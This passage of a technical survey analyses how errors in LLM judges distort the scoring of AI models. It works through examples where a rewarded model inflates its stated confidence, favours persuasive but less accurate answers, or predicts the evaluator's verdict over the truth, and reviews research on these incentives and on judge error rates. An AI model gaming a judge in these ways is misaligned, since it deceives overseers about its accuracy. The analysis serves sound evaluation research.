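(0.6 − 0.2p − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.625 − 0.25p

A model whose confidence in its answer is 0.9 should report 0.40, and one whose confidence is 0.1 should report 0.60, so the more confident model should state less confidence. Without any correction, the best reports would be 0.42 and 0.58, so the correction makes the reversal slightly worse. In general, the best report changes with the model's belief at the rate J/Ĵ, where Ĵ is the evaluator's estimate of J. As long as the evaluator believes the judge is informative, whether the best reports keep the same order as the beliefs depends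 only on the sign of the true J.

Reversal also affects which answer the model chooses. Under the calibration reward of Damani and colleagues, the best report, q, still gives an average reward of q². With 60 per cent flips, the average reward is 0.18 for an answer that the model believes with probability 0.9 and 0.34 for one that it believes with probability 0.1. The model does best by giving the second answer, "Venus", and reporting 0.58.

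### What an average error rate hides

An evaluator might assume an error rate of 10 per cent because it measured that rate against trusted labels. But the judge could reach that overall rate by flipping 60 per cent of labels on a tenth of the questions and about 4.4 per cent on the rest. A check of 100 random questions would find about ten errors whether the errors were spread evenly or concentrated like this. If they were concentrated, about six would come from the bad tenth, but the evaluator would notice only if it knew which questions to group together.

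Suppose the model can tell the two groups apart, and the evaluator corrects for a 10 per cent error rate on every question. For a belief of 0.9, the best report is about 0.96 on the ordinary questions and 0.40 on the bad ones. Weighted by group size, these reports average exactly 0.90, so comparing average confidence with average accuracy would not reveal the distortion.

If the model cannot tell the groups apart, and its beliefs are unrelated to them, it faces a 10 per cent chance of a flipped label on every question. The correction is then right, and answering honestly is the model's best strategy. The relevant error rate is therefore conditional on everything the model can observe, so it depends on the model as well as the judge. During training, a model could begin to detect a pattern in the judge's mistakes even though the judge has not changed.

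Concentrated errors also do disproportionate harm. The flips on the bad questions make up 6 per cent of all labels, but a model that learns the judge's usual verdict on each question will be wrong on 10 per cent of questions. In a related example from Diochnos, which uses a simple class of rules, an attacker who chooses which labels to flip can make the learner wrong on a share ε of cases by changing slightly more than ε/2 of the labels, because flipping a bare majority within each affected group is enough.

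### Numerical grades

Large errors can leave the incentive to be honest unchanged when they are added to a numerical score. Suppose the model receives S(r, Y) + ξ, where ξ is a random error with a finite mean that does not depend on the report. The error shifts the expected score of every report by the same amount, so the best report is still p. The only harm is added variance. If ξ has a standard deviation of 10, ten times the range of the Brier score, the evaluator needs a million questions to estimate an average score with a standard error of 0.01.

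The result is similar when the model forecasts a grade. Let G be the judge's grade, equal to the true grade plus an error, and let r be the model's forecast. The model's score is 2rG − r², which is the squared-error score without the term −G², which the forecast cannot affect. The forecast with the highest expected score is the mean of G. Errors that average zero do not change this mean, however large they are, but a judge that is half a grade too generous on average raises it by half a grade.

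If the error has no finite mean, the expected score and the best report are both undefined. The usual example is the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that the average of a thousand draws varies as much as a single draw. A judge that grades from 1 to 10 cannot make such errors, but its limited scale creates another problem by making the average error depend on the true grade. The judge can only grade too low when an answer deserves a 10, and too high when it deserves a 1.

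A pass-or-fail label is the extreme case of a limited scale. The judge's error, Z − Y, averages −e1 for correct answers and e0 for wrong ones. Its effect on the expected score depends on the report, so even a modest rate of wrong labels can change which report has the best expected score, while a huge additive error cannot.

### Noise conditions in learning theory

Learning theorists have studied wrong labels since the 1980s and have defined a series of conditions on the errors, from strict to permissive. They usually want a rule that sorts cases into two classes, whereas an evaluator wants honest probabilities, so a condition can be sufficient for learning the rule but not for eliciting the probabilities. The table applies each condition to a model that reports q, its best report under an uncorrected strictly proper score.

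| Condition | Limit on the flip rate | What the reports preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The same for all items, below 1/2 | The order of beliefs and the side of 1/2 |
| Class-conditional | One rate for each true label, with e0 + e1 below 1 | The order of beliefs |
| Massart | Varies by item, but never exceeds a constant below 1/2 | The side of 1/2 |
| Tsybakov | May approach 1/2, but on few items | The side of 1/2, sometimes barely |
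| Agnostic | None on individual items | Neither |

Random noise is the easiest to handle. Diochnos shows that if each label flips with probability η, a rule's rate of disagreement with the labels is η plus (1 − 2η) times its true error. With 40 per cent flips, a rule that is wrong on 5 per cent of cases disagrees with 41 per cent of the labels, and one that is wrong on 15 per cent disagrees with 43 per cent. The noise shrinks the gap between the rules from 10 percentage points to 2, and his bound on the number of examples rises by a factor of 25. Since J = 1 − 2η when the two error rates are equal, this factor is 1/J², which also appears in the variance of the surrogate score.

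The learner in this theorem needs to know an upper limit on η that is below one half. Diochnos describes how to estimate this limit from the noisy data, since a perfect rule disagrees with the labels at rate η. The method assumes that η is below one half and that the learner's set of rules includes a perfect one, so it does not contradict the two-worlds proof. If the judge flipped 90 per cent of labels, the opposite of the perfect rule would disagree with only 10 per cent of them, and the learner would choose it if it were available.

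Massart noise lets the flip rate vary between items. When the rate on an item is η(x) in both directions,

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2η(x))·(p − 1/2)

so the report stays on the correct side of one half. The order of reports across items can change, though. A belief of 0.9 on a question with 40 per cent flips becomes a report of 0.58, while a belief of 0.7 on one with 5 per cent flips becomes 0.68. A user who kept only the most confident answers would keep the wrong one.

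Massart noise is much harder to handle than random noise, even for classification. According to *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021), a moderate number of examples contains enough information to identify a nearly optimal halfspace, but finding it may take too much computation. A halfspace is a rule that compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Known efficient algorithms reach an error close to η, the upper limit on the flip rate, even if the average flip rate is far lower. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm that uses only averages over the data, as most known methods do, can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The judge's worst items therefore determine what such an algorithm can guarantee, even if those items are rare.

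The Tsybakov condition allows some items to be almost pure noise. It requires that, for every t up to 1/2, the share of items with a flip rate of at least 1/2 − t be at most A·t^(α/(1−α)), where A is positive and α lies between 0 and 1. With A = 1 and α = 1/2, for example, at most 5 per cent of items may have a flip rate of 45 per cent or more. In *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) established how fast a learner can improve under this condition, closing a gap of about twenty years' standing between the known upper and lower bounds. With n examples, the lowest achievable excess error is proportional to n^(−1/(2−α)). Halving it takes about twice the data when α is near 1 and four times the data when α is near 0. Their algorithm divides the items into regions of similar noise and treats each almost as a Massart problem.

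As t approaches zero, the Tsybakov condition requires items with a flip rate of one half or more to have probability zero. The judge that flips 60 per cent of labels on a tenth of the questions therefore violates both the Massart and the Tsybakov conditions. It fits only the agnostic setting, in which an adversary may corrupt any fraction of the labels below one half. Learning is still possible there, but the learner's goal is to predict the labels almost as well as the best available rule. This doesn't solve the problem for a developer who wants the truth, because a rule that predicts the judge's labels well can reproduce the judge's errors.

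### Ranking models without trusted labels

An evaluator who only wants to know which model is better needs less information. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) ask when a judge's grades determine the true ranking of several models, given unlimited data but no trusted labels. They assume constancy, meaning that the judge confuses grades at the same rates for every model, with an optional exception for its own answers. They also assume that the judge does not flip labels, meaning that better answers are less likely to get the lowest grade.

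With two grades, these assumptions are enough to rank the models by accuracy, though not to find the accuracies themselves. A model with accuracy a has a pass rate of e0 + J·a, so if J is positive and both e0 and J are the same for all models, the most accurate model has the highest pass rate. One judge is enough if e0 and J are the same without exception. If a judge may grade its own answers differently, two judges and four models are enough.

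With three or more grades, the ranking may be impossible to determine even under the same assumptions. Vossler and colleagues prove this geometrically, but it can also be shown with a small example. A judge gives model A the grades 1, 2 and 3 on 20, 40 and 40 per cent of questions, and gives them to model B on 40, 10 and 50 per cent. If the judge is perfect, A has the higher average grade, 2.2 against 2.1. If the judge grades 1s and 3s correctly but gives a 3 to half of the answers that deserve a 2, the true averages are 1.8 for A and 2.0 for B. Both possible judges satisfy the assumptions, since each treats the two models alike and never gives the lowest grade to an answer that deserves a higher one. The labels therefore do not determine which model is better. Adding more judges does not remove the problem in general.

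Some real rankings are less fragile. Vossler and colleagues tested five benchmarks by relaxing constancy step by step and checking how much the estimated ranking changed. On the science questions of GPQA, the conversations of MTBench and the summaries of SummEval, the relaxed rankings correlated above 0.95 with the original ones. The correlation fell to 0.86 on the mathematics problems of Omni-MATH and to 0.77 on MMLU Pro, a set of professional knowledge questions. MMLU Pro uses only two grades, so the favourable theorem applies to it, but that theorem assumes constancy, which the test relaxed.

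Ignoring uncertainty about the judge also made the intervals around models' ranks too narrow. On MMLU Pro, ordinary 95 per cent intervals from resampling the data contained a model's true rank only 47 per cent of the time. Intervals that accounted for uncertainty about the judge always contained the true rank on MMLU Pro, but only 74 per cent of the time on Omni-MATH. The judges on both benchmarks were two small models from 2024, which the researchers chose because they were imperfect, so a stronger judge might do better.

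### What a model learns from a fallible evaluator

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers how an evaluator's mistakes affect the model in training. Eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021, means training a model to report honestly what it believes about facts that its developers cannot observe. In one example, a model says whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer who cannot detect subtle bugs supplies the labels.

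In Friedl and colleagues' framework, the model gives a single answer rather than a probability. An answer is honest if the model considers it the most likely to be true, and the model earns a reward if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. They distinguish noisy mistakes, which the model cannot predict, from systematic ones, which it can learn. Formally, a mistake is learnable if the model's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth.

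If the engineer mislabels 10 per cent of code at random, a model that believes some code is correct with probability 0.9 expects it to pass with probability 0.82. The model would do best to state 0.82 instead of 0.9 if asked for a probability, but to answer honestly if asked for a single verdict. At a flip rate of 60 per cent, the pass probability falls to 0.42 and the dishonest verdict earns more reward on average. Errors that look random can also be learnable in this sense. An engineer who approves 40 per cent of incorrect code (e0 = 0.4) and rejects 10 per cent of correct code (e1 = 0.1) is informative, with J = 0.5, but approves code that has a 30 per cent chance of being correct with probability 0.55. The model should then call the code correct even though it believes the code is probably broken.

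The first theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" model is dishonest and predicts the evaluator instead. A robustly capable model behaves optimally under every change to its environment, which no real system does. A single dishonest answer is also enough to make a model count as dishonest. The theorem therefore shows that the reward favors predicting the evaluator over honesty, but not how often a real model would lie.

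The second theorem applies even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. In that case, an honest model and one that predicts the evaluator give the same answers in training and earn the same rewards, so a method that selects only on rewarded behaviour may produce either. After training, they differ on code whose bugs the engineer would miss. The argument resembles the two-worlds proof, but with two models that earn identical rewards instead of two beliefs that produce identical labels. It proves that training could produce the dishonest model, but not how likely that is. It also doesn't rule out methods that use more than behaviour, such as feedback based on a model's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest.

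A proper score only has to make honesty the best strategy on the questions it scores, whereas Friedl and colleagues want the model to stay honest after training, when no reward depends on its answer. A perfectly reliable judge during training would therefore solve the scoring problem but not theirs. Their first theorem also assumes that the model's answer affects only its reward, so it does not cover a model whose answers can influence the judge's mistakes.

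## When the answer influences the judge's error

A model can learn to predict the judge's mistakes even when it cannot affect them, but it has more to gain when it can also cause them. Noise that the model can influence is called endogenous. It can come from the model's stated confidence, from the wording of its answer, or from training, which moves the model towards the kinds of answers that the judge gets wrong.

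### Stated confidence

Suppose the judge sees the report r along with the answer. Let q(r) be the chance of a pass, which now varies with the report. The expected Brier score is

−q(r)(1 − r)² − [1 − q(r)]r²

and its slope is zero where

2(q − r) + (2r − 1)q′(r) = 0

Without the second term, the best report would be r = q, as it is for a judge that ignores the report. The second term is the gain from influencing the judge, where q′(r) is the rate at which the chance of a pass rises with the report and 2r − 1 is how much better a pass scores than a fail. If the judge trusts stated confidence, a higher report makes a pass more likely. This pushes reports above one half higher, because a pass scores better there, and reports below one half lower, because a fail scores better there.

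Take a judge that assesses the answer correctly with probability 1 − λ and otherwise defers to the model, passing the answer with probability r. Then

q(r) = (1 − λ)p + λr

and, for λ below one half, the best report is

r = p + λ(2p − 1) / [2(1 − 2λ)]

or the nearest number between 0 and 1. A model that believes "Mercury" with p = 0.7 should report 0.767 at λ = 0.2 and 0.85 at λ = 0.3. From λ = 0.375 onwards it should claim certainty. The gain is small at first: at λ = 0.2, exaggerating improves the expected score only from −0.210 to −0.207. At λ = 0.375, claiming certainty improves it to −0.188. More confident models reach certainty sooner, and for p = 0.9 a λ of one sixth is enough.

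The log score is more robust to this judge because it still heavily penalizes a very confident report if the judge fails the answer. At p = 0.7, the best report under this score is 0.75 for λ = 0.2 and 0.83 for λ = 0.375.

An evaluator who tests the judge only on honest reports could miss the problem. With λ = 0.2 and an honest report of 0.7, the judge passes 14 per cent of wrong answers and fails 6 per cent of correct ones. These errors cancel, so the pass rate is still 70 per cent. Using those two rates in the surrogate correction strengthens the incentive to overreport. The correction divides by J = 0.8, which magnifies the report's effect on the corrected label and raises the best report from 0.767 to 0.80. The evaluator would have to use the error rates that apply at each report. For this judge, (Z − λr)/(1 − λ) is an unbiased estimate of the true label whatever the model reports, so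 a score based on it rewards honesty again.

### Wording

Hiding the stated confidence from the judge sets q′(r) to zero. But the judge still has to read the answer, so the model can influence the judge's error through the way it words the answer.

Suppose the model can answer a question plainly or persuasively. The plain answer is true with probability 0.8, and the judge errs on it 10 per cent of the time in each direction, so it passes with probability

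0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The persuasive answer is true with probability only 0.6. When it is wrong, however, the judge passes it 70 per cent of the time, and when it is correct the judge fails it only 5 per cent of the time. It passes with probability

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.85

A reward for passing therefore favours the answer that is less likely to be true, and so does the calibration reward of Damani and colleagues when the labels come from the judge. With true labels, an honest model's expected reward is 0.64 for the plain answer and 0.36 for the persuasive one. With the judge's labels, the expected rewards are 0.55 and 0.72 if the model reports the chance of a pass. Even if the model always states its real confidence, the persuasive answer has the higher expected reward, at 0.66 compared with 0.54.

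This effect arises because the error rates differ between two answers to the same question. Fixed error rates with a positive J did not produce it. A smaller difference than the one in the example can be enough. With e1 at 0.05, the persuasive answer wins whenever the judge passes more than 42.5 per cent of its wrong versions.

A surrogate correction that uses the judge's error rates for plain answers gives the persuasive answer a 94 per cent chance of being true, since (0.85 − 0.1)/0.8 ≈ 0.94. The rates for persuasive answers give the right figure, (0.85 − 0.7)/0.25, or 60 per cent, but for the same report the corrected score then has about seven times the variance of the plain answer's. To use the rates for persuasive answers, the evaluator has to know which answers count as persuasive, and the model can invent styles for which nobody has measured the error rates.

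### Training against the judge

Each training step that rewards passes makes persuasive answers more common. The table shows how the example changes as their share grows. The last column shows the result of the surrogate correction, using the error rates the evaluator measured before training, when every answer was plain.

| Persuasive answers | True accuracy | Pass rate | e0 | J | Estimated accuracy |
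|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 74.0% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 10% | 78% | 75.1% | 0.21 | 0.69 | 81% |
| 50% | 70% | 79.5% | 0.50 | 0.42 | 87% |
| 100% | 60% | 85.0% | 0.70 | 0.25 | 94% |

Measured accuracy rises from 80 to 94 per cent while true accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent. The judge treats each answer as it did before, and only the mix of answers has changed. Shifting one answer in ten is enough to double e0.

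Trusted labels collected before training do not measure the judge's error rates after training. A limit on the label noise is useful in training only if it holds for every answer the model could learn to write, which is a much stronger condition than a low error rate on the answers the model writes now.

### Leakage and the margin for honesty

An evaluator who cannot describe how the judge responds to every possible report may still be able to bound how much a report affects the judge. Leakage, written ε, is the most that a party's own report can shift the probabilities of the label used to score it. For the deferring judge with λ = 0.2, the chance of a pass for "Mercury" rises from 0.56 at r = 0 to 0.76 at r = 1, so the leakage is 0.2.

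Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, calculates how leakage affects honesty in a general setting. Advisers submit reports in ordinary language, someone acts on them, and a mechanism later pays each adviser according to a label. Because a report can be a whole text, the analysis covers wording as well as stated confidence. Della Penna compares the label in use with a reference label that the adviser's own report cannot directly influence. The largest gap between the probabilities of the two labels is ε, which includes any fixed bias in the judge as well as the shift that the report causes. For a pass-or-fail label, the gap is the difference in the chance of a pass.

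The other quantity is the label sensitivity L, which bounds how much the expected payment can change per unit change in the label's probabilities. If payments lie between a and b, L can be set to b − a. The Brier score has L = 1. The log score has L of about 6.9 if reports stay between 0.001 and 0.999, and no finite L without such limits.

Suppose an honest report beats some false report by a margin γ under the reference label. Della Penna proves that it still beats it by at least

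γ − 2Lε

under the label in use. The proof compares the two reports separately. Replacing the reference label can lower the expected payment for the honest report by at most Lε, and it can raise the payment for the false report by at most Lε. If the adviser also has an outside interest worth up to D in the resulting decision, honesty is safe when γ exceeds D + 2Lε.

No smaller constant than 2 would work in general. To show this, Della Penna uses a payment of 1 if the adviser calls the label correctly and 0 otherwise, where a report above one half is a call of "pass" and any other report is a call of "fail". The adviser believes that the chance is exactly one half, and L is 1. Two cases then differ in the source of the error:

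- In manipulation, calling "pass" raises the chance of a pass to 1/2 + ε. The honest report earns 1/2 and the false one earns 1/2 + ε, so lying gains ε.
- In pandering, the judge passes with probability 1/2 + ε whatever the adviser reports. The honest report earns 1/2 − ε and the false one 1/2 + ε, so lying gains 2ε.

Della Penna summarises the bound as half manipulation and half pandering. In the example, the split is slightly different, because pandering alone reaches the full 2ε. Half of that loss comes from the bias against the honest report and half from the bias in favour of the false one. An evaluator who limits only the shift that the report itself causes can replace 2Lε with Lε. The comparison is then with the label an honest report would have received, which may still be biased.

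The gain from lying is smaller under the Brier score. Suppose the adviser again believes that a pass has probability one half. An honest report leaves that probability unchanged, for an expected score of −0.25. Reporting 1/2 + ε raises the probability of a pass to 1/2 + ε, and the expected score becomes −0.25 + ε². With ε = 0.1, lying gains 0.01, compared with 0.1 under the calling payment. The gain is smaller because a pass and a fail score the same at a report of one half, so shifting the label's probability there doesn't change the expected score. The shift raises the score only as the report moves away from one half, and the report moves by only ε.

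This protection disappears for other beliefs. If a model can raise the chance of a pass from p to p + ε and then report the new chance, its Brier score improves by

ε(2p − 1) + ε²

For p = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, the gain is 0.05, and the linear term contributes 0.04 of it. The Brier score therefore resists slight manipulation only when the model is close to undecided.

For a model that can report any probability, no positive ε guarantees exact honesty, because the margin (r − p)² can be arbitrarily small. But the theorem limits how far a model can misreport and still improve its expected score. With ε = 0.02, the limit is 20 percentage points under the Brier score. When judge errors were at most 2 per cent and did not depend on the report, the limit was four points. The limit is weaker here because a tiny change in the report could cause the whole shift in the label, whereas with fixed errors the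 gain from a misreport shrinks with its size.

Paying more does not help against leakage. Multiplying every payment by 10 makes both γ and L ten times larger, so it does not change whether γ exceeds 2Lε. In the pandering example, the profit from lying also grows tenfold. Higher payments can outweigh an adviser's outside interest D, but only if γ already exceeds 2Lε.

An evaluator without a reference label can construct one by running the same judge on a report drawn from a distribution fixed in advance, instead of on the party's own report. Della Penna calls this a ghost reference and proves that its ε is at most twice the smallest value any reference could achieve. ε is therefore defined for every judge, but it may still be large.

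### Influence as a bonus

The judge's bias can also be treated as a bonus. For a report r, the expected Brier score under the judge's label is the expected score under the true label plus

[q(r) − p](2r − 1)

If the bias q(r) − p is the same for every belief, this term depends only on the report. By the earlier result on smooth bonuses from *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, honest reporting then remains optimal only if the term is constant. Because the term is zero at r = 1/2, it can be constant only if it is zero everywhere, which requires an unbiased judge. Applying the result here is an inference, because the paper studies approval gates, where the bonus is permission to act without supervision and the score uses true outcomes.

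For approval gates, the paper also calculates the size of the exaggeration. Let a(r) be the chance of approval and w the value of approval relative to the weight on the Brier score. When w is small and a(r) is smooth, the best report is approximately

p + w·a′(p)/2

With w = 0.1 and a chance of approval that rises one for one with the report, the model overstates its confidence by 0.05. Under the log score, it overstates by w·a′(p)·p(1 − p), which is at most half as much. With a sharp approval threshold, as in the earlier example, a model whose belief is close enough to the threshold reports the threshold itself.

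Small exaggerations are hard to detect because the number of outcomes needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration. The paper's bound implies that about 2,400 outcomes are enough to detect an exaggeration of 0.05 with 5 per cent error rates. These must be true outcomes, because comparing the reports with a judge's labels would confuse exaggeration with the judge's own bias.

The researchers tested these predictions on 100 arithmetic, factual and coding tasks with known answers. For each task they drew up to 32 answers from Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. They measured confidence by the average probability the model gave to its own tokens, because its stated confidence varied too little to be useful. In an earlier run, the model had stated certainty for 93 per cent of the selected answers and a confidence of 0.95 for the rest. A program scored each answer by adding a Brier score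 against the truth to a bonus for confidence above a threshold, then picked the answer with the highest total. The researchers tested 540 configurations, varying the number of answers, the bonus, the threshold and the random seed.

Without a bonus, picking the best of 32 answers halved the Brier penalty compared with taking a single answer. With the largest bonus, worth four times the weight on the Brier score, the penalty was 41 per cent higher than without one. The selected answers also clustered just above the confidence threshold of 0.7. On tasks where the model's accuracy was below that threshold, 66 per cent of selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19 per cent of single answers. Random selection also gave 19 per cent, so the bonus, not the sampling, caused the clustering. All five hypothesis tests had the same results on two other small models, Gemma 2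 and Yi, although the researchers had revised two of the tests after first specifying them.

The results confirm that selecting answers for such a payoff favours inflated confidence. They do not show that a model would learn to inflate its confidence, because the researchers trained no model and the program applied the payoff directly. One of the five tests is also weak evidence for the mechanism. Inflation was concentrated on hard tasks, as predicted, but this was also true when answers were selected at random, which suggests that the model was already overconfident on those tasks.

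One theoretical result in the same paper does concern training. It assumes that a model's reports vary around an average with symmetric noise, such as a normal distribution, and that training follows the gradient of the expected reward. When the average equals p, the Brier score contributes no slope, because overstatements and understatements cancel. If the chance of approval rises with the report, it contributes a positive slope, so training moves the average upwards however small the bonus is. This result depends on the noise being symmetric. The paper gives an example with reports confined to the range from 0 to 1 in which the gradient at the honest report is zero or even negative. With a sharp threshold, a search that tries only nearby reports can also stay at the honest one, since a slightly higher report earns no bonus.

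Many training methods penalise a model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself. If the reference is calibrated and stays fixed, a strong penalty limits the inflation. According to the paper, if developers replace the reference with the latest model after each round, the penalty slows the inflation but doesn't prevent it. By the same reasoning, the penalty would slow a drift towards persuasive answers.

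### Reports that change the event itself

Swaying a judge does not change which planet is closest to Earth, but some reports do change the fact they describe. For example, a public prediction about the stock market can move prices (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*). Predictions that affect their own outcome are called performative. Classical theory assumes that predictions are not performative, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that lists this assumption explicitly.

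A forecaster whose report influences the event has mathematically the same incentive as one whose report influences a judge. Let f(r) be the chance that the event happens after the forecaster reports r. The best report under the Brier score satisfies the condition derived above, with f in place of q. Oesterheld and colleagues generalize this condition to differentiable scores and any number of outcomes. If f(r) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2r, the best report is again 0.767, even though every label is correct.

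Performative prediction differs, however, in what counts as an honest report. The model's belief about "Mercury" is 0.7 whatever it tells the judge. A performative forecaster's belief depends on its report, so Oesterheld and colleagues ask for a fixed point, a report that matches the forecaster's belief once the report is public. An event can have more than one fixed point. If a forecast of 10 per cent for a bank failure reassures depositors and one of 90 per cent starts a run, both forecasts may be accurate. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists what to incentivise in such cases as an open problem. With a judge, the goal is clearly for the model to report its belief, but the evaluator cannot observe whether it has done so.

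Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best reports under proper scores are generally not fixed points. For events with two outcomes and bounded influence, they show that some scores bring the best report as close to a fixed point as desired, but that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. The two-outcome case can be illustrated with a strictly proper score for which

S(r, 1) − S(r, 0) = e^(kr)

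The best report then satisfies r − f(r) = f′(r)/k, so a large k limits manipulation. With k = 10, the forecaster in the example should report 0.725 instead of 0.767. But the score then hardly rewards accuracy at low probabilities, since the incentive to be accurate is about 22,000 times weaker near zero than near one. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that strictly proper scores fail to deter manipulation of a two-outcome event, and constructs a simple class of scores that discourages it in a model with audits.

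Forecasts often change events by influencing decisions. Suppose a doctor asks for the cure rates of two treatments and then uses the better one. Treatment A cures 50 per cent of patients and B cures 10 per cent. An honest forecaster leads the doctor to choose A and expects a Brier score of −0.25. By claiming that A cures only 5 per cent, the forecaster makes the doctor choose B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and expects −0.09. The lie goes undetected because nobody observes what A would have done. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* addresses this kind of problem. If a forecast is conditional on suitable variables, it cannot change its own target, but classical proper scores still fail to elicit correct forecasts.

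*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes the incentive to steer the doctor by making two or more forecasters compete. With two forecasters, each receives its own score minus the other's. If both know the same cure rates and report them honestly, the difference is zero on average under either treatment, so neither gains by steering. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum competition can achieve this. In a toy environment, models trained with a zero-sum objective did not learn to manipulate outcomes. The same training removed manipulation from models that had already learned it, faster and more completely than taking away the incentive did.

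### Which remedies carry over to a judge

The algebra suggests that both the exponential score and zero-sum competition would reduce the incentive to manipulate a judge. For the deferring judge, the only fixed point is r = p, so a remedy that leads a model to report the fixed point also makes its report honest. Suppose two models state their confidence in the same answer, the judge defers to the average of their reports with λ = 0.2, and one model honestly reports 0.7. If the other reports r, its expected Brier score minus the honest model's is −0.8(r − 0.7)², so it does best by also reporting 0.7. This assumes that the models share a belief and do not collude.

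Neither remedy prevents pandering. If the same judge passes every answer with an extra probability of 0.1, the fixed point moves from 0.7 to 0.825. Two competing models would then both do best by reporting 0.825, which accurately predicts the judge's verdict but is false as a statement about the answer.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* proposes that, for approval gates, a separate critic model that is not rewarded for approval report the confidence. This does not solve the problem if a judge's labels determine the critic's score, because the critic then has the same incentive to sway the judge as the original model had.

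Withholding the report works for a judge but not for a public forecast. A judge can grade "Mercury" without seeing the 70 per cent, whereas a forecast that nobody sees cannot inform a decision. Della Penna's definition of leakage reflects this difference by excluding the influence that advice has through the decision it informs. A mechanism such as Hudson's has to deal with that influence separately. A later section discusses random checks against trusted labels and stricter limits on what the judge can see.

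An evaluator can measure manipulation without trusted labels by showing the judge versions of the same answer that differ in stated confidence or wording, then comparing their pass rates. This comparison does not detect a bias that affects every version equally, and measuring that bias requires trusted labels.

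## What has been measured about the errors of LLM judges

The calculations so far depend on whether a judge's error rates stay below a known limit on every item, whether those rates are the same for every kind of answer, and whether its verdicts stay the same when the evaluator asks again. For judges without a reference answer, measurements give clear evidence against the first two conditions. The third is better supported, at least for pass-or-fail verdicts.

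### Error rates with and without a reference answer

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) measured both error rates against labels that involve no human opinion. Han, Zhou and Yuan computed the true answers to 755 questions about perovskite solar cells from a database of 45,441 device records. Six question-answering systems, all built on the open model Qwen3-14B, produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4 per cent were correct. Three judges graded every answer, given the reference answer, the material that the system had retrieved, or only the question and answer. The table gives their error rates and the discrimination J calculated from them.

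| Judge | Information | e0 | e1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference answer | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and answer only | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference answer | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | Question and answer only | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.13 |
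| Qwen3-8B | Reference answer | 17.0% | 7.3% | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 25.6% | 44.5% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | Question and answer only | 58.0% | 22.4% | 0.20 |

Claude Opus 5.5 is close to a perfect judge when it has the reference answer, but without it marks three in ten correct answers as wrong. Retrieved material hardly helped, because many of the questions ask for a median or a trend over hundreds of papers and the judge saw at most eight passages. For Qwen3-14B without a reference, J = 0.13, and the surrogate correction would multiply the variance of the score by about 90 for a model that assigns a probability of 0.2.

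Raw agreement overstates how well these judges grade. Since only a fifth of the answers were correct, a judge that failed every answer would agree with the truth 79.6 per cent of the time, compared with 84.9 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 without a reference. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns of the same effect in safety grading, where judges label most responses "safe" and so would often agree with one another by chance.

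A reference answer also helped in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), where a judge graded the same 500 pairs with different aids. The judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and on wrong answers, corresponds to J = 0.84 with the reference answer, 0.70 with relevant knowledge instead, and 0.29 with neither. Part of the reference's advantage arises because correct answers in that test repeat it. The paper concludes that a reference helps when only one answer is acceptable but does harm when many are, as with summaries.

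*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes failures in which a judge given a reference answer follows its own knowledge when the two conflict. A judge that has absorbed the popular belief about Venus might therefore mark "Mercury" wrong even when it matches the reference.

LLM judges can be too lenient or too strict, so an evaluator can't assume the direction of their errors. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that the judges tended to pass wrong answers when they had no reference answer. Adding one reversed as many as 85 per cent of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes mostly agreed with human judgments. But the judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, was too strict. Measured against human raters,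 it passed about 3 per cent of wrong answers and failed 15 per cent of correct ones, some of them because they were accurate but underspecified.

### Where the average error rate misleads

Han and colleagues' results by question type suggest that J is not well above zero on every item. Claude Opus 5.5 was the strongest judge in the study, but without a reference its Cohen's kappa was at most 0.09 on two of the seven question types, those that compare two materials and those that ask for a trend over several years. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and it is zero exactly when J is zero. The judge could therefore barely tell right answers from wrong ones on these questions, even though its overall J was 0.58. With the reference, its kappa on them was at least 0.90.

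The errors also depended on which system wrote the answer. One of the six systems could query the device database in SQL. Without a reference, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46.6 per cent of that system's wrong answers, and the pass rate implies that it failed about 16 per cent of the correct ones. For the other five systems together, the published totals imply that it passed about 7 per cent of wrong answers and failed about 42 per cent of correct ones.

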